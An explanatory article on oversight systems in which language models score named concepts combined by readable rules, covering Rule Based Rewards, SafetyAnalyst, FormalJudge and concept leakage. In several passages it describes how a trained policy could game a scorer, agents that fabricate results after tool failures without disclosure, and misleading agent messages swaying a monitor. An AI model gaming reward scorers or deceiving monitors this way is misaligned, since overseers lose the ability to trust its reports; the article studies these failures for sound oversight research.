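# Language Models That Score Named Concepts for Transparent Oversight Rules, and Where the Design Fails

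## How a model's ratings of named concepts become a decision

Companies that run AI systems produce far more text than people can check, including chatbot replies, practice answers written during training, and logs of software agents. They increasingly use another large language model to check it. The simplest version is a holistic judge, which receives a text and returns one overall verdict, such as "unsafe" or "7 out of 10". A holistic judge is cheap and needs little preparation, but a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show why the text lost three points.

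In another design, people write down the properties they care about, a language model rates the text on each property separately, and a short formula turns the ratings into a decision. Anyone can read the formula, but nobody can inspect the model's ratings in the same way.

### The list, the scorer and the rule

The design starts from a list of concepts. A concept is a property that people have named and described in words, and that a text can have, lack, or have to some degree. The wording matters. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) treats "diabetes" as a rough keyphrase and "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" as a concept, because only the question has a definite answer for every patient record. The paper also notes that even smoking status has endless variants, such as whether the patient has quit, or substance use more broadly.

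Such a list is called a rubric. It is a set of checkable statements, or criteria, usually with a weight for each. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which give each dimension of quality its own graded score, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition.

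The scorer, which papers also call a grader, verifier or judge, is the language model that rates each concept. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) shows one way to get a number from it. The model receives a prompt containing a hospital note and a yes-or-no question, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This is a soft score, which falls between 0 and 1. A hard score is 1 if "yes" is the most probable next word and 0 if it is not.

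The aggregation rule then turns the concept scores into a verdict. It may be a weighted sum with a threshold, a small decision tree or a few if-then rules. It must use only these scores and be short enough to read.

Suppose a company wants to catch chatbot replies that try to get personal information from users. Its staff pick three concepts and give them weights of 3, 2 and −2. The last weight is negative because consent counts in the reply's favour. They flag any reply whose weighted total exceeds 1.5. For one reply, the scorer rates the three concepts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7.

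| Concept | Weight | Soft score | Contribution | Hard score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for private data | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Misleads the user | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The user has consented | −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | | 1 |

The soft scores total 1.7, so the system flags the reply. Rounding the same scores at 0.5 lowers the total to 1, and the system allows the reply. Most of the drop comes from consent, where rounding 0.7 up to 1 subtracts 0.6. Rounding the low score for misleading down to 0 subtracts another 0.4, and rounding up the score for the request for private data adds back 0.3.

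So the choice between soft and hard scores can decide a case by itself, and each has advantages. Soft scores preserve the scorer's uncertainty. When McInerney and colleagues replaced them with hard scores, their predictions got worse on every task, by about 0.02 to 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hard scores have a plain meaning. A person asked whether a bird has a grey breast answers no if it doesn't. Feng and colleagues note that a soft scorer may return 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head, and then it is hard to say what the 0.2 measures. Some systems use scores that are even further from a yes-or-no answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the initial concept score measures how close a text is to the concept's description after a separate model converts both into lists of numbers.

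### What an auditor can check

An auditor of the invented system can read the three concepts and ask whether a fourth is missing, such as whether the user is a child. The concepts are complete if perfect ratings of them would be enough to reach the right decision. The auditor can also dispute the weights, see every score, redo the sum and work out how close the decision was. The total is 3.1 minus twice the consent score, so the system would have let the reply through if the scorer had rated consent at 0.8 or above.

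In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model assigns a topic and nine true-or-false attributes to a prompt and a response, and eight written rules convert those values into verdicts. Under one rule, a refusal counts as justified if the topic is sensitive and the user asked for a method or for step-by-step instructions. Lyu and Rahmani store the attribute values and the rule that applied, so anyone can recompute a verdict without running the language model again. They also used a solver, a program that searches for logical conflicts, to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case.

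None of that shows whether the topic really was sensitive. If the language model wrongly rated it as sensitive, the rule still returns "justified refusal", and the stored record still passes a line-by-line check. Lyu and Rahmani say that the correctness of the attributes needs separate validation.

People can do some of that validation by rating a sample of texts themselves and comparing their ratings with the scorer's. But they can't recover how the scorer reached a particular number. The 0.7 for consent might reflect a user who typed "yes, go ahead" or a conversation that was merely friendly, and the record doesn't show which.

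Asking the scorer to explain its ratings produces more output from the same opaque model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how labels affect a judge model's rankings and written explanations. The judge compared pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from older extraction software, while only the labels beside them changed: no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or an official-looking badge that carried no information. The analysis included cases where the explanation changed but the ranking did not, and it found substantial shifts towards the labels. Judgments were markedly more stable under a stricter procedure, in which the judge had to write down evidence with quoted passages and could not edit it before scoring. That stability is useful, but it does not establish that the stated reasons produced the score.

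Visible weights can at least reveal a problem, though finding its likely cause may take a second set of labels. McInerney and colleagues fitted a formula to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and found coronary atherosclerosis among its most heavily weighted factors, which made little clinical sense to them. The strange weight disappeared when they fitted the same kind of formula to the hospital's own diagnosis codes instead of the language model's answers. They suspect that the model had been answering the atherosclerosis question badly.

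### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its modern form, using images. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist asking whether the system would still predict severe arthritis if it did not think there was a bone spur. An ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels to a grade, so the radiologist has no way to ask it this.

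Koh and colleagues built the system from two maps. The first, g, takes the input x to a list of concept values. The second, f, takes the concept values to the final label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). f receives information about the x-ray only through the concepts, which is why the word "bottleneck" is used. In the invented example, g is the scorer and f is the weighted sum with its threshold. Koh and colleagues did not require f to be readable, though. They used a single layer of weights for birds, but a small neural network for x-rays.

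Researchers had built such systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks trained directly on the final answer then overtook them. Koh and colleagues describe their 2020 work as a return to the idea. Their versions came close to the directly trained networks in accuracy and slightly beat them on the x-rays.

There is more than one way to train the two maps, and the choice affects what the concept values mean. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

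- In independent training, f learns from the true concept values that people supplied, and g learns separately to predict those values. The two meet only when the system is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, errors included. If a scorer habitually saw consent where there was none, an f trained this way could learn to give consent less weight.
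- In joint training, both learn at once, and a number λ sets how much getting the concepts right counts against getting the label right. As λ shrinks towards zero the system turns into an ordinary neural network with concept names attached.

The bottleneck also lets a person intervene by correcting a concept score, after which the rule recomputes the decision. If a reviewer reads the flagged reply and sees that the user never agreed to anything, the reviewer can change consent from 0.7 to 0. This restores the 1.4 points that consent had subtracted and raises the soft total from 1.7 to 3.1, well above the threshold. Under hard scoring, the same correction matters more because it raises the total from 1 to 3 and changes the decision from pass to flag.

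Intervention depends on the scores being the only route to the decision. If the company had also fed the whole reply into the final step, in case the list of concepts was incomplete, that step could have estimated consent directly from the reply, and the reviewer's correction would not have removed that estimate. Koh and colleagues give this as the drawback of any such side channel. They also note that changing a value inside the system shows how its prediction depends on that value, but not whether the concept causes the outcome in the world. For example, swelling may help to predict arthritis without causing it.

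Correct values don't always help, either. In one jointly trained x-ray model with a very low λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the final grade slightly less accurate. The predicted values had drifted away from the concepts they were named after. Independent training did best when a simulated expert corrected every concept, and slightly worse than the other methods when nobody corrected any. This is expected, because its f had learned only from true values.

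### Rating any concept that words can describe

Koh and colleagues needed concept values as well as a final label for every training example, and they list this as a drawback. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, blame the "enormous human cost" of this labelling for how poorly the approach scaled. Adding a concept also meant another round of labelling and training.

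Language models removed this labour in stages. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), the language model GPT-3 proposed candidate concepts for each class of image, and CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, supplied the scores. A few months later, McInerney and colleagues had a radiologist write out the questions they would ask of a chest x-ray report, such as "Does this patient have a normal cardiac silhouette?", and had a general-purpose language model answer them with no labelled examples of any concept. The team scored 105 features this way but still needed labelled outcomes to fit the weights. The company in the invented example sets its weights by hand, so it doesn't need labelled outcomes either, and it could add a concept such as "the user is a child" by typing it into its list.

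Doing without concept labels also removes a way to test the scorer. Koh and colleagues could hold back some of their labels and measure how often g got each concept right. A scorer that answers a newly written question has no such labels to check it against. McInerney and colleagues therefore had the radiologist label 50 reports by hand to check the answers, but the design doesn't require this.

### From verdicts to training rewards

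Concept scores have two main uses. One is to judge outputs, for example when the company flags a reply, compares two chatbots or decides which transcripts a person should read. The other is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns to heat the room when it is cold.

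For a chatbot, the action is a whole reply, and no instrument can measure directly how good a reply is. The usual substitute is a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number for how good the reply is, and that number becomes the reward. The number shows no more about the reasons behind the rating than the holistic judge's "7 out of 10" does.

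A rubric can replace the reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the scorer checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights of those the reply meets, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the scorer reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. The implicit version did better overall in their experiments, but it has no open rule for combining the criteria. A language model also wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria for each question, so people can read the criteria but did not choose them. Having people write the criteria is laborious. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a medical test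 set.

Calculating an explicit reward differs only a little from flagging. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common version that uses hard scores. Ignoring the signs of the weights, it adds up those of the desirable criteria a reply meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights to give a reward between 0 and 1. The company would have to reverse the signs of its weights, since good replies should now get high numbers. The reply in the example earns 2 for consent, 2 for not misleading the user, and nothing for private data, because it asked for some. Its reward is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the scorer had found no consent, the reward would have been 2/7, or about 0.29.

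A wrong consent score in flagging lets one bad reply through, and a reviewer may still catch it. If the score is used in training, the policy learns from the error. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 replies to each prompt from the current policy, had the scorer rate them, and updated the policy from the results without a reviewer checking the scores first.

Three questions help determine whether the design is worth using. The first is how much accuracy is lost when a decision is based only on a short list of named concepts, compared with using a holistic judge or a model that can use everything in the text.

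A concept score may carry information about things other than the concept it is named for. The 0.7 for consent, for example, might partly reflect the scorer's general impression that the reply is harmless. Researchers call this leakage, and it would mean that the readable formula adds up something other than the concepts it lists.

A policy trained on the scores may learn to score well without having the named property. For example, a chatbot could get the higher reward by obtaining real consent, or it could game the scorer by steering users into typing something that looks like consent.

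## Oversight systems built from concept scores

Three systems published between 2024 and 2026 apply the design to different jobs. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. SafetyAnalyst, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, screens users' requests. FormalJudge, from a team at Peking University and other Chinese institutions, checks the logs of AI agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a booking site. The developers report good results for all three, but how much those results show depends on where the test cases came from and who decided the right answers.

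### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some human raters ranking replies about self-harm preferred those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such a preference often means collecting new ratings. The team wanted rules it could edit directly and that were more specific than the broad principles in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, such as "choose the response that is less harmful".

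The concepts are 21 yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's values or includes disallowed content. Whether a statement counts for or against the reply depends on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a "hard refusal", which consists of a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A user who mentions wanting to die should get a "soft refusal", which declines to give methods but responds to the person's distress. A soft refusal must also encourage the user to seek professional help, which is undesirable in a hard refusal. Harmless requests should simply get an answer.

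The scorer receives the conversation and a description of the policy and gives each statement a soft score, the probability of "yes". Mu and colleagues chose a scorer trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

They also grouped the statements into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To get each class's probability, they multiplied the scores that define it, then rescaled the five products to add up to 1. In a simplified example, an ideal hard refusal needs only an apology, a refusal and no judgmental language. If the scorer gives these 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, their product is about 0.77 before rescaling.

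The reward is a linear sum:

R_total = R_existing + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_existing is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness ratings. Each feature φ is a concept score or class probability, with weight w. Hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals have 23, and requests the chatbot should answer have 18.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, one reply was a perfect refusal, two had flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one contained the forbidden content. The written policy determined their order, so nobody had to rank them. Mu and colleagues then fitted the weights to reproduce that order, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. For each pair of replies, the penalty was max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)). If the better reply gets 2.0 and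 the worse one 1.4, the penalty is 0.4, and it is zero once the gap reaches 1.

This procedure makes the weights harder to interpret than one would expect from so few. They correct the existing reward model's errors, so a small weight on apologies might mean apologies matter little or that the existing model already rewards them. An apology also affects the sum twice, through its own weight and through the classes it helps to define. R_existing is itself a single number from an opaque model.

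Simpler versions did nearly as well as the one with fitted weights. In tests on a medium-sized chatbot, the fitted weights scored 94.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. Weights that the researchers set by hand, from 1 for the ideal class to −1 for disallowed content, scored 93.1, and multiplying them by ten gave 92.9. Leaving out the existing reward model on safety prompts gave 92.7. The differences are small given standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9, so a company might reasonably prefer the more readable version.

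#### How well the scorer understood the concepts

People contributed mainly by labelling 518 replies by hand, statement by statement. Mu and colleagues then revised the scorer's prompts to bring its answers closer to these labels. Average accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest scorer and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. They measured accuracy on the same labelled set they had used to tune the prompts, so it may be lower on new text.

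The average also hides large differences in accuracy between concepts. The largest scorer was right about threatening language 99.6% of the time and about insults 99.2%. It did worst, at 82.9%, on judging whether a reply fully complied with the request, which depends on whether the answer is complete and accurate.

A scorer that misjudges the concepts can still produce a useful reward. The smallest scorer was right about insulting language only 2% of the time, yet the reward fitted to its scores ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one in only 5.2% of comparisons for hard refusals. The fitting works as long as the scores differ consistently between good and bad replies, which can happen even if a score doesn't measure the concept it is named after. An auditor therefore can't infer from a reward's correct rankings that its labels are accurate.

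#### What the training achieved

The main comparison was between a chatbot trained only on helpfulness data, one also trained on human safety ratings, and one trained with Rule Based Rewards. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table, so it is low if either one is low.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1, human judges | F1, automated test |
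|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The lead of 97.1 over 91.7 comes from answering more safe requests. The chatbot trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content, so a developer who cared more about preventing such content than about avoiding needless refusals would choose it. The lead over the helpfulness-only chatbot is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance.

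A second test gives stronger evidence that safety improved, because it used a separate safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. The automated test in the table used the same concept scores as the training, although with hard scores and new prompts. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, Llama Guard 2 classified 85.7% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's replies as safe. The figure was 95.2% with Rule Based Rewards and 98.8% with human ratings.

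The human-ratings chatbot was also a second attempt. The first version refused every safe request in the test because too few of its training examples gave a needless refusal a low rating. Mu and colleagues found the problem only after training and repaired the data by hand. Rule Based Rewards don't require examples of needless refusals in the training data, because the formula penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

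### SafetyAnalyst

Rule Based Rewards apply a fixed list of concepts to every reply of a given type. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write out the possible consequences of a chatbot complying with each request. The model lists the people and groups who might be affected, the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It labels every effect by its likelihood, its extent (from "minor" to "major"), and whether it is immediate. The result is a "harm-benefit tree".

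The team had five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write such trees for about 19,000 prompts. It then trained two small models to imitate their output, one for harms and one for benefits.

Although the consequences form a tree, the aggregation rule is not a decision tree. It is a sum over every effect:

H = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

The W terms are weights for the effect's labels, and γ discounts effects that are delayed or beneficial. Benefits count negatively toward H, and the system classes the request as unsafe if H is above zero. Of the rule's 28 weights, 16 are for kinds of harmful action, such as deception or defamation, and the rest cover likelihood, extent, timing and benefits. Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless labeled prompts.

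One example is the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" The largest harm is damage to the social standing of people at risk of fraud, which adds 0.21 to the score. Two risks of financial loss add 0.07 each, and three educational benefits subtract 0.13 each. With the smaller effects included, the total is −0.05, so the system classes the request as safe by a narrow margin. A reader can see which harms and benefits produced that result and dispute any of them.

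The weights are also meant to be adjustable. A service for vulnerable users could give deception more weight, which would make the phishing request unsafe. A community could label its own set of prompts and refit all 28 weights to them. Li and colleagues propose such adjustments but leave testing them on different populations to future work. They also suggest that a business could raise the weight for financial loss, but the 28 weights cover kinds of action rather than kinds of effect, so someone would first have to add that weight to the formula.

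The sum also depends on how many effects the model lists, so the length of the list influences the verdict even though length is not one of the named concepts. Multiplying the average numbers of stakeholders, actions and effects gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 90 for a harmless one. A model that listed more minor variations of the same harm would raise the score, even if every label were reasonable.

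#### Benchmark results and cost

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with GPT-4, WildGuard (a small model that outputs a safety label directly) and several other systems. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the system flags.

| Test set | Prompts | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
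| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Average, weighted by prompts | 17,159 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |

WildGuard did better than SafetyAnalyst on four of the six rows, but SafetyAnalyst's average is much better than WildGuard's and about equal to GPT-4's. SafetyAnalyst's advantage over WildGuard comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, which supplies more than half of the prompts and includes languages in which WildGuard failed, such as Tamil and Marathi.

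Only WildGuardTest includes safe prompts, so a system that flagged everything would score 100 on the other sets. Only the two WildGuardTest rows therefore test whether a system can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Those are the two rows where SafetyAnalyst trails WildGuard, by 0.8 and 5.9 points.

The extra detail makes SafetyAnalyst slower. It needed 6.12 seconds per prompt on one high-end chip, against 0.22 for WildGuard, though running the harm and benefit models in parallel would halve SafetyAnalyst's time. Much of the detail also had little effect on the verdict. Shuffling the extent labels lowered F1 on the ordinary WildGuardTest prompts only from 90.9 to 90.7, and shuffling everything about benefits lowered it to 89.9. Shuffling the likelihood labels had a larger effect, lowering it to 82.0.

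The team also paid 126 people to judge whether individual items in the trees were plausible. For the small models' trees, 76.5% of the ratings for items naming stakeholders were favourable, but only 54.4% of the ratings for harmful effects were. The system can therefore reach a verdict that matches the benchmark from a list of harms that many readers would dispute, which makes the tree a weaker explanation even when the verdict is right.

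### FormalJudge

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *FORMALJUDGE* that language models are better at answering small factual questions than at combining the answers. In their system, a language model answers only small, "atomic" questions about an agent's log. A program in Dafny, a programming language for writing software with provable properties, combines the answers, and the Z3 solver checks the logic. Ordinary software, not a language model, reads facts already stored in structured fields, such as prices and dates.

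In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, which breaks the date rule, so the verdict is "unsafe". A holistic judge might overlook the mismatch.

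For a test called Deceivers, Zhou and colleagues wrote 15 yes-or-no questions to detect agents that invent results after a tool fails. Five formulas combine the answers, and a log counts as deceptive if any formula is true. The simplest is:

tool error AND substantive answer AND NOT disclosed

In one case, an agent had to summarise a briefing on media ethics. Its file reader failed, but the agent still wrote a detailed memo about the briefing's three main dilemmas and didn't mention the failure. The answers were yes, yes and no, so the formula was true. A holistic judge called the agent honest, even when the judge reasoned step by step first.

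#### What the proof leaves unproved

The proof shows only that the verdict follows from the atomic answers and the formula. As with Lyu and Rahmani's recorded rules, a wrong answer from the scorer still yields a valid derivation. If the scorer misclassified a polite closing line in the memo as an admission that the file hadn't opened, "Disclosed" would become true and the formula above would become false. Three of the five formulas require that the agent disclosed nothing, so this one mistake would make all three false.

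Errors also accumulate. If three answers are each correct 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are correct about 86% of the time. A wrong answer doesn't always change the verdict, but the solver can't detect one.

The trip example shows how a formula can also go wrong. The user said the hotel stay must start on the arrival day, but the formula requires only that check-in is on or after that day. A hotel booked from 17 March would therefore pass and leave the traveller without a room for the first night. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system's remaining errors come mainly from breaking down the request and reading the log, and that formal verification alone can't resolve them.

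They also describe the system as immune to persuasion, because the verifier uses only recorded actions and results and ignores the agent's explanations. This is true of the solver, but the scorer has to read the agent's final message to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem, so a misleading message could still affect the answer the solver receives.

#### Results

FormalJudge, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the scorer, was more accurate than a plain holistic judge running on the same model in all 21 combinations of agent and test set. Averaged over seven agents, the gain was about 28 percentage points on Deceivers. It was 16 points on Agent-SafetyBench, which tests for unsafe actions, and 9 on VitaBench, which tests whether agents respect constraints on deliveries, restaurants and travel. Zhou and colleagues report an overall average gain of 16.6%.

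With a 7-billion-parameter model as the scorer, FormalJudge identified deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent with more than 90% accuracy. The accuracy of holistic judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

The Deceivers results need some caution because FormalJudge's rule contained the test's own definition of deception. The researchers broke the agent's tools and counted a log as deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. The first formula is almost word for word the same, while the plain holistic judge had to infer what "deceptive" meant.

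Elsewhere, the reference answers came largely from language models. The general procedure was a majority vote of three leading models, but the detailed set-up for VitaBench lists only Claude Opus 4.5. The scorer may share some mistakes with these references. But the holistic judges used the same model as the scorer, so shared mistakes can't easily explain the whole gap.

It is also unclear how much the formal proof contributes. Once the atomic answers are fixed, ordinary code can evaluate "error and substantive and not disclosed" with the same result. Zhou and colleagues found that judges that wrote their own Python scripts performed worse than FormalJudge, but those judges also had to devise their own checks. The reported results include no version that combined FormalJudge's 15 questions with ordinary code, so the gain may come mostly from people having chosen good questions. On VitaBench,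 the solver did not do all the combining, because the system also included an "aggregator" language model.

In a further experiment, agents received the Dafny rules they had broken and tried again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score had risen from 70.7% to 99.8%, and the smallest agent's from 30.8% to 49.4%. Precise feedback helped, but the scores can't show how much of the gain was safer behaviour, because the agents had read the conditions they needed to meet and another language model decided whether they passed.

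### Sums, trees and logical formulas

In the weighted sum used by the invented company from the previous section, an auditor can see how close a case is. The auditor can also see that consent, weighted −2, fully cancels deception, weighted 2, which the company may not have intended. A weighted sum can't easily express an absolute prohibition, because other concepts can outweigh a violation unless the violation's weight exceeds all of theirs combined.

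A logical version might flag a reply if it misleads the user, or if it asks for private data without consent. Under this rule, consent never excuses deception. With hard scores of 1 for private data, 0 for misleading and 1 for consent, the reply passes. An auditor can see that changing either misleading to 1 or consent to 0 would reverse the verdict, so those two answers are worth checking by hand. A solver can also check the rules for contradictions, as Lyu and Rahmani did. The drawback is that a doubtful answer counts as much as a certain one, and the verdict doesn't show that it was a close call.

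Harm-benefit trees give the most concrete reasons, since each item names who might be hurt and how. But an auditor can't approve the list of concepts in advance, because every request gets a new list. Li and colleagues report that, for a request to write a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under a year old, the tree left out the physical harm to the babies. An auditor who notices that a fixed list is missing a concept can add it for all cases, but each new tree may omit something different.

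Logical systems can have the same problem. On Agent-SafetyBench, a language model broke the safety requirement into conditions and wrote Dafny rules for the task. Anyone can read those rules, but somebody would have to read a new set for each kind of task, whereas Rule Based Rewards have only three sets of weights.

### Production use

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company had used this design in its safety work since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use it in later models. The deployed versions may differ from the published one. VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* reports that, according to Lilian Weng of OpenAI, the method had "greatly evolved" since the company began exploring it for GPT-4. Mu and colleagues describe their content policy as a simplified example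 that does not reflect any real one. OpenAI's statement is evidence that it found the method useful, but outsiders can't audit the rules that shaped a particular chatbot.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different reward for GPT-5, which multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with the safety policy. A very helpful answer that seriously violates the policy gets 0.9 × 0 = 0. A safe refusal that suggests an alternative might get 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Because the scores are multiplied, any answer with a safety score of zero gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. If they were added, the refusal would win only if safety had enough weight.

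The product of the two scores is even easier to read than Rule Based Rewards but less informative. A single safety score covers a whole section of policy, so a low score doesn't show which clause the answer broke. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse. They also more often judged the new model's answers to be the more helpful ones. The comparison supports rewarding partial help over flat refusal, but it didn't test whether two broad scores work better than twenty narrow ones.

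Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that checks chatbot answers against logical rules. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and the service turns it into variables and formal rules. Language models then translate a chatbot's answer into values for those variables, and a logical check compares them with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. That figure does not measure how often the service also passes incorrect ones.

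AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, is more cautious. It warns that accuracy depends on the translation into variables and that a "valid" result covers only what those variables capture. In its example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. The service only reports its findings, and the customer decides whether to block the answer.

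The builders have shown that these systems can work, but they haven't tested what happens when someone tries to raise a concept score without having the property. Li and colleagues included 796 adversarial prompts, and SafetyAnalyst did worse on them than on ordinary ones, but those prompts used general tricks for getting past chatbots' safeguards. Zhou and colleagues had a model insert 348 violations into agents' logs using 14 prepared strategies, but they didn't test an agent that learns from each detection and tries again.

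Rule Based Rewards came closest, because the policy trained directly on the scores and people then checked the result. But in the main experiments, the policy trained on each safety prompt only once. Longer training on the same criteria would give it many more chances to find the scorer's mistakes.

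## Why a concept score can carry more than its name says

A score for consent leaks if it also reflects other features of the reply that help predict the verdict. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines a leak as information about the target that passes through the concept scores but is missing from the concept labels.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as:

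I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the right verdict, ĉ ("c-hat") is the soft score, and c is the hard value of the concept, present or absent. H is the uncertainty that remains, and the vertical bar means "once you know". The formula takes the uncertainty about the verdict when you know only whether the concept is present, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when you also know the soft score.

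Suppose every reply in a batch asks for private data, so the concept is always present, but only half the replies deserve a flag. The scorer gives 0.9 to those and 0.6 to the rest. Both numbers round to "present", so the hard score leaves the two verdicts equally likely, and H(y | c) is 1 bit. Anyone who sees the soft score knows the verdict, so H(y | ĉ, c) is 0. The leak is the difference, 1 bit, which is the maximum for two equally likely verdicts. If the scorer swapped its two numbers in a tenth of cases, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the leak would be 0.53 bits.

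Researchers disagree about what c should be. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but takes c to be the true value of the concept. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's "hard" could refer to true labels or rounded predictions, since their models learn from the former but use the latter afterwards. The choice makes no difference in the example, because the scorer's rounded answer is always correct, but it would matter if the lower score were 0.4, which would wrongly round to "absent".

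| Scores for "flag" and "allow" | Leak beyond the rounded score | Leak beyond the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 and 0, after rounding 0.9 and 0.4 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The rounded version needs no concept labels and measures how much information rounding would remove. By that definition, a hard score can never leak, even if the scorer's mistakes correlate perfectly with the verdict. The true-value version catches such mistakes, but someone has to label the concepts, and people may disagree about whether a reply "misleads the user". The true-value version is still better for an audit because the score's name refers to the concept, not to the scorer's rounded estimate of it.

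Two other measures also use true values. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a score reveals about the verdict, subtract how much the true concept reveals, divide by the total uncertainty about the verdict, and count negative results as zero. *CBM-Bench* (2026) has adopted this measure. Because the result is a net figure, a score that loses as much information about its own concept as it gains from elsewhere can show no leak.

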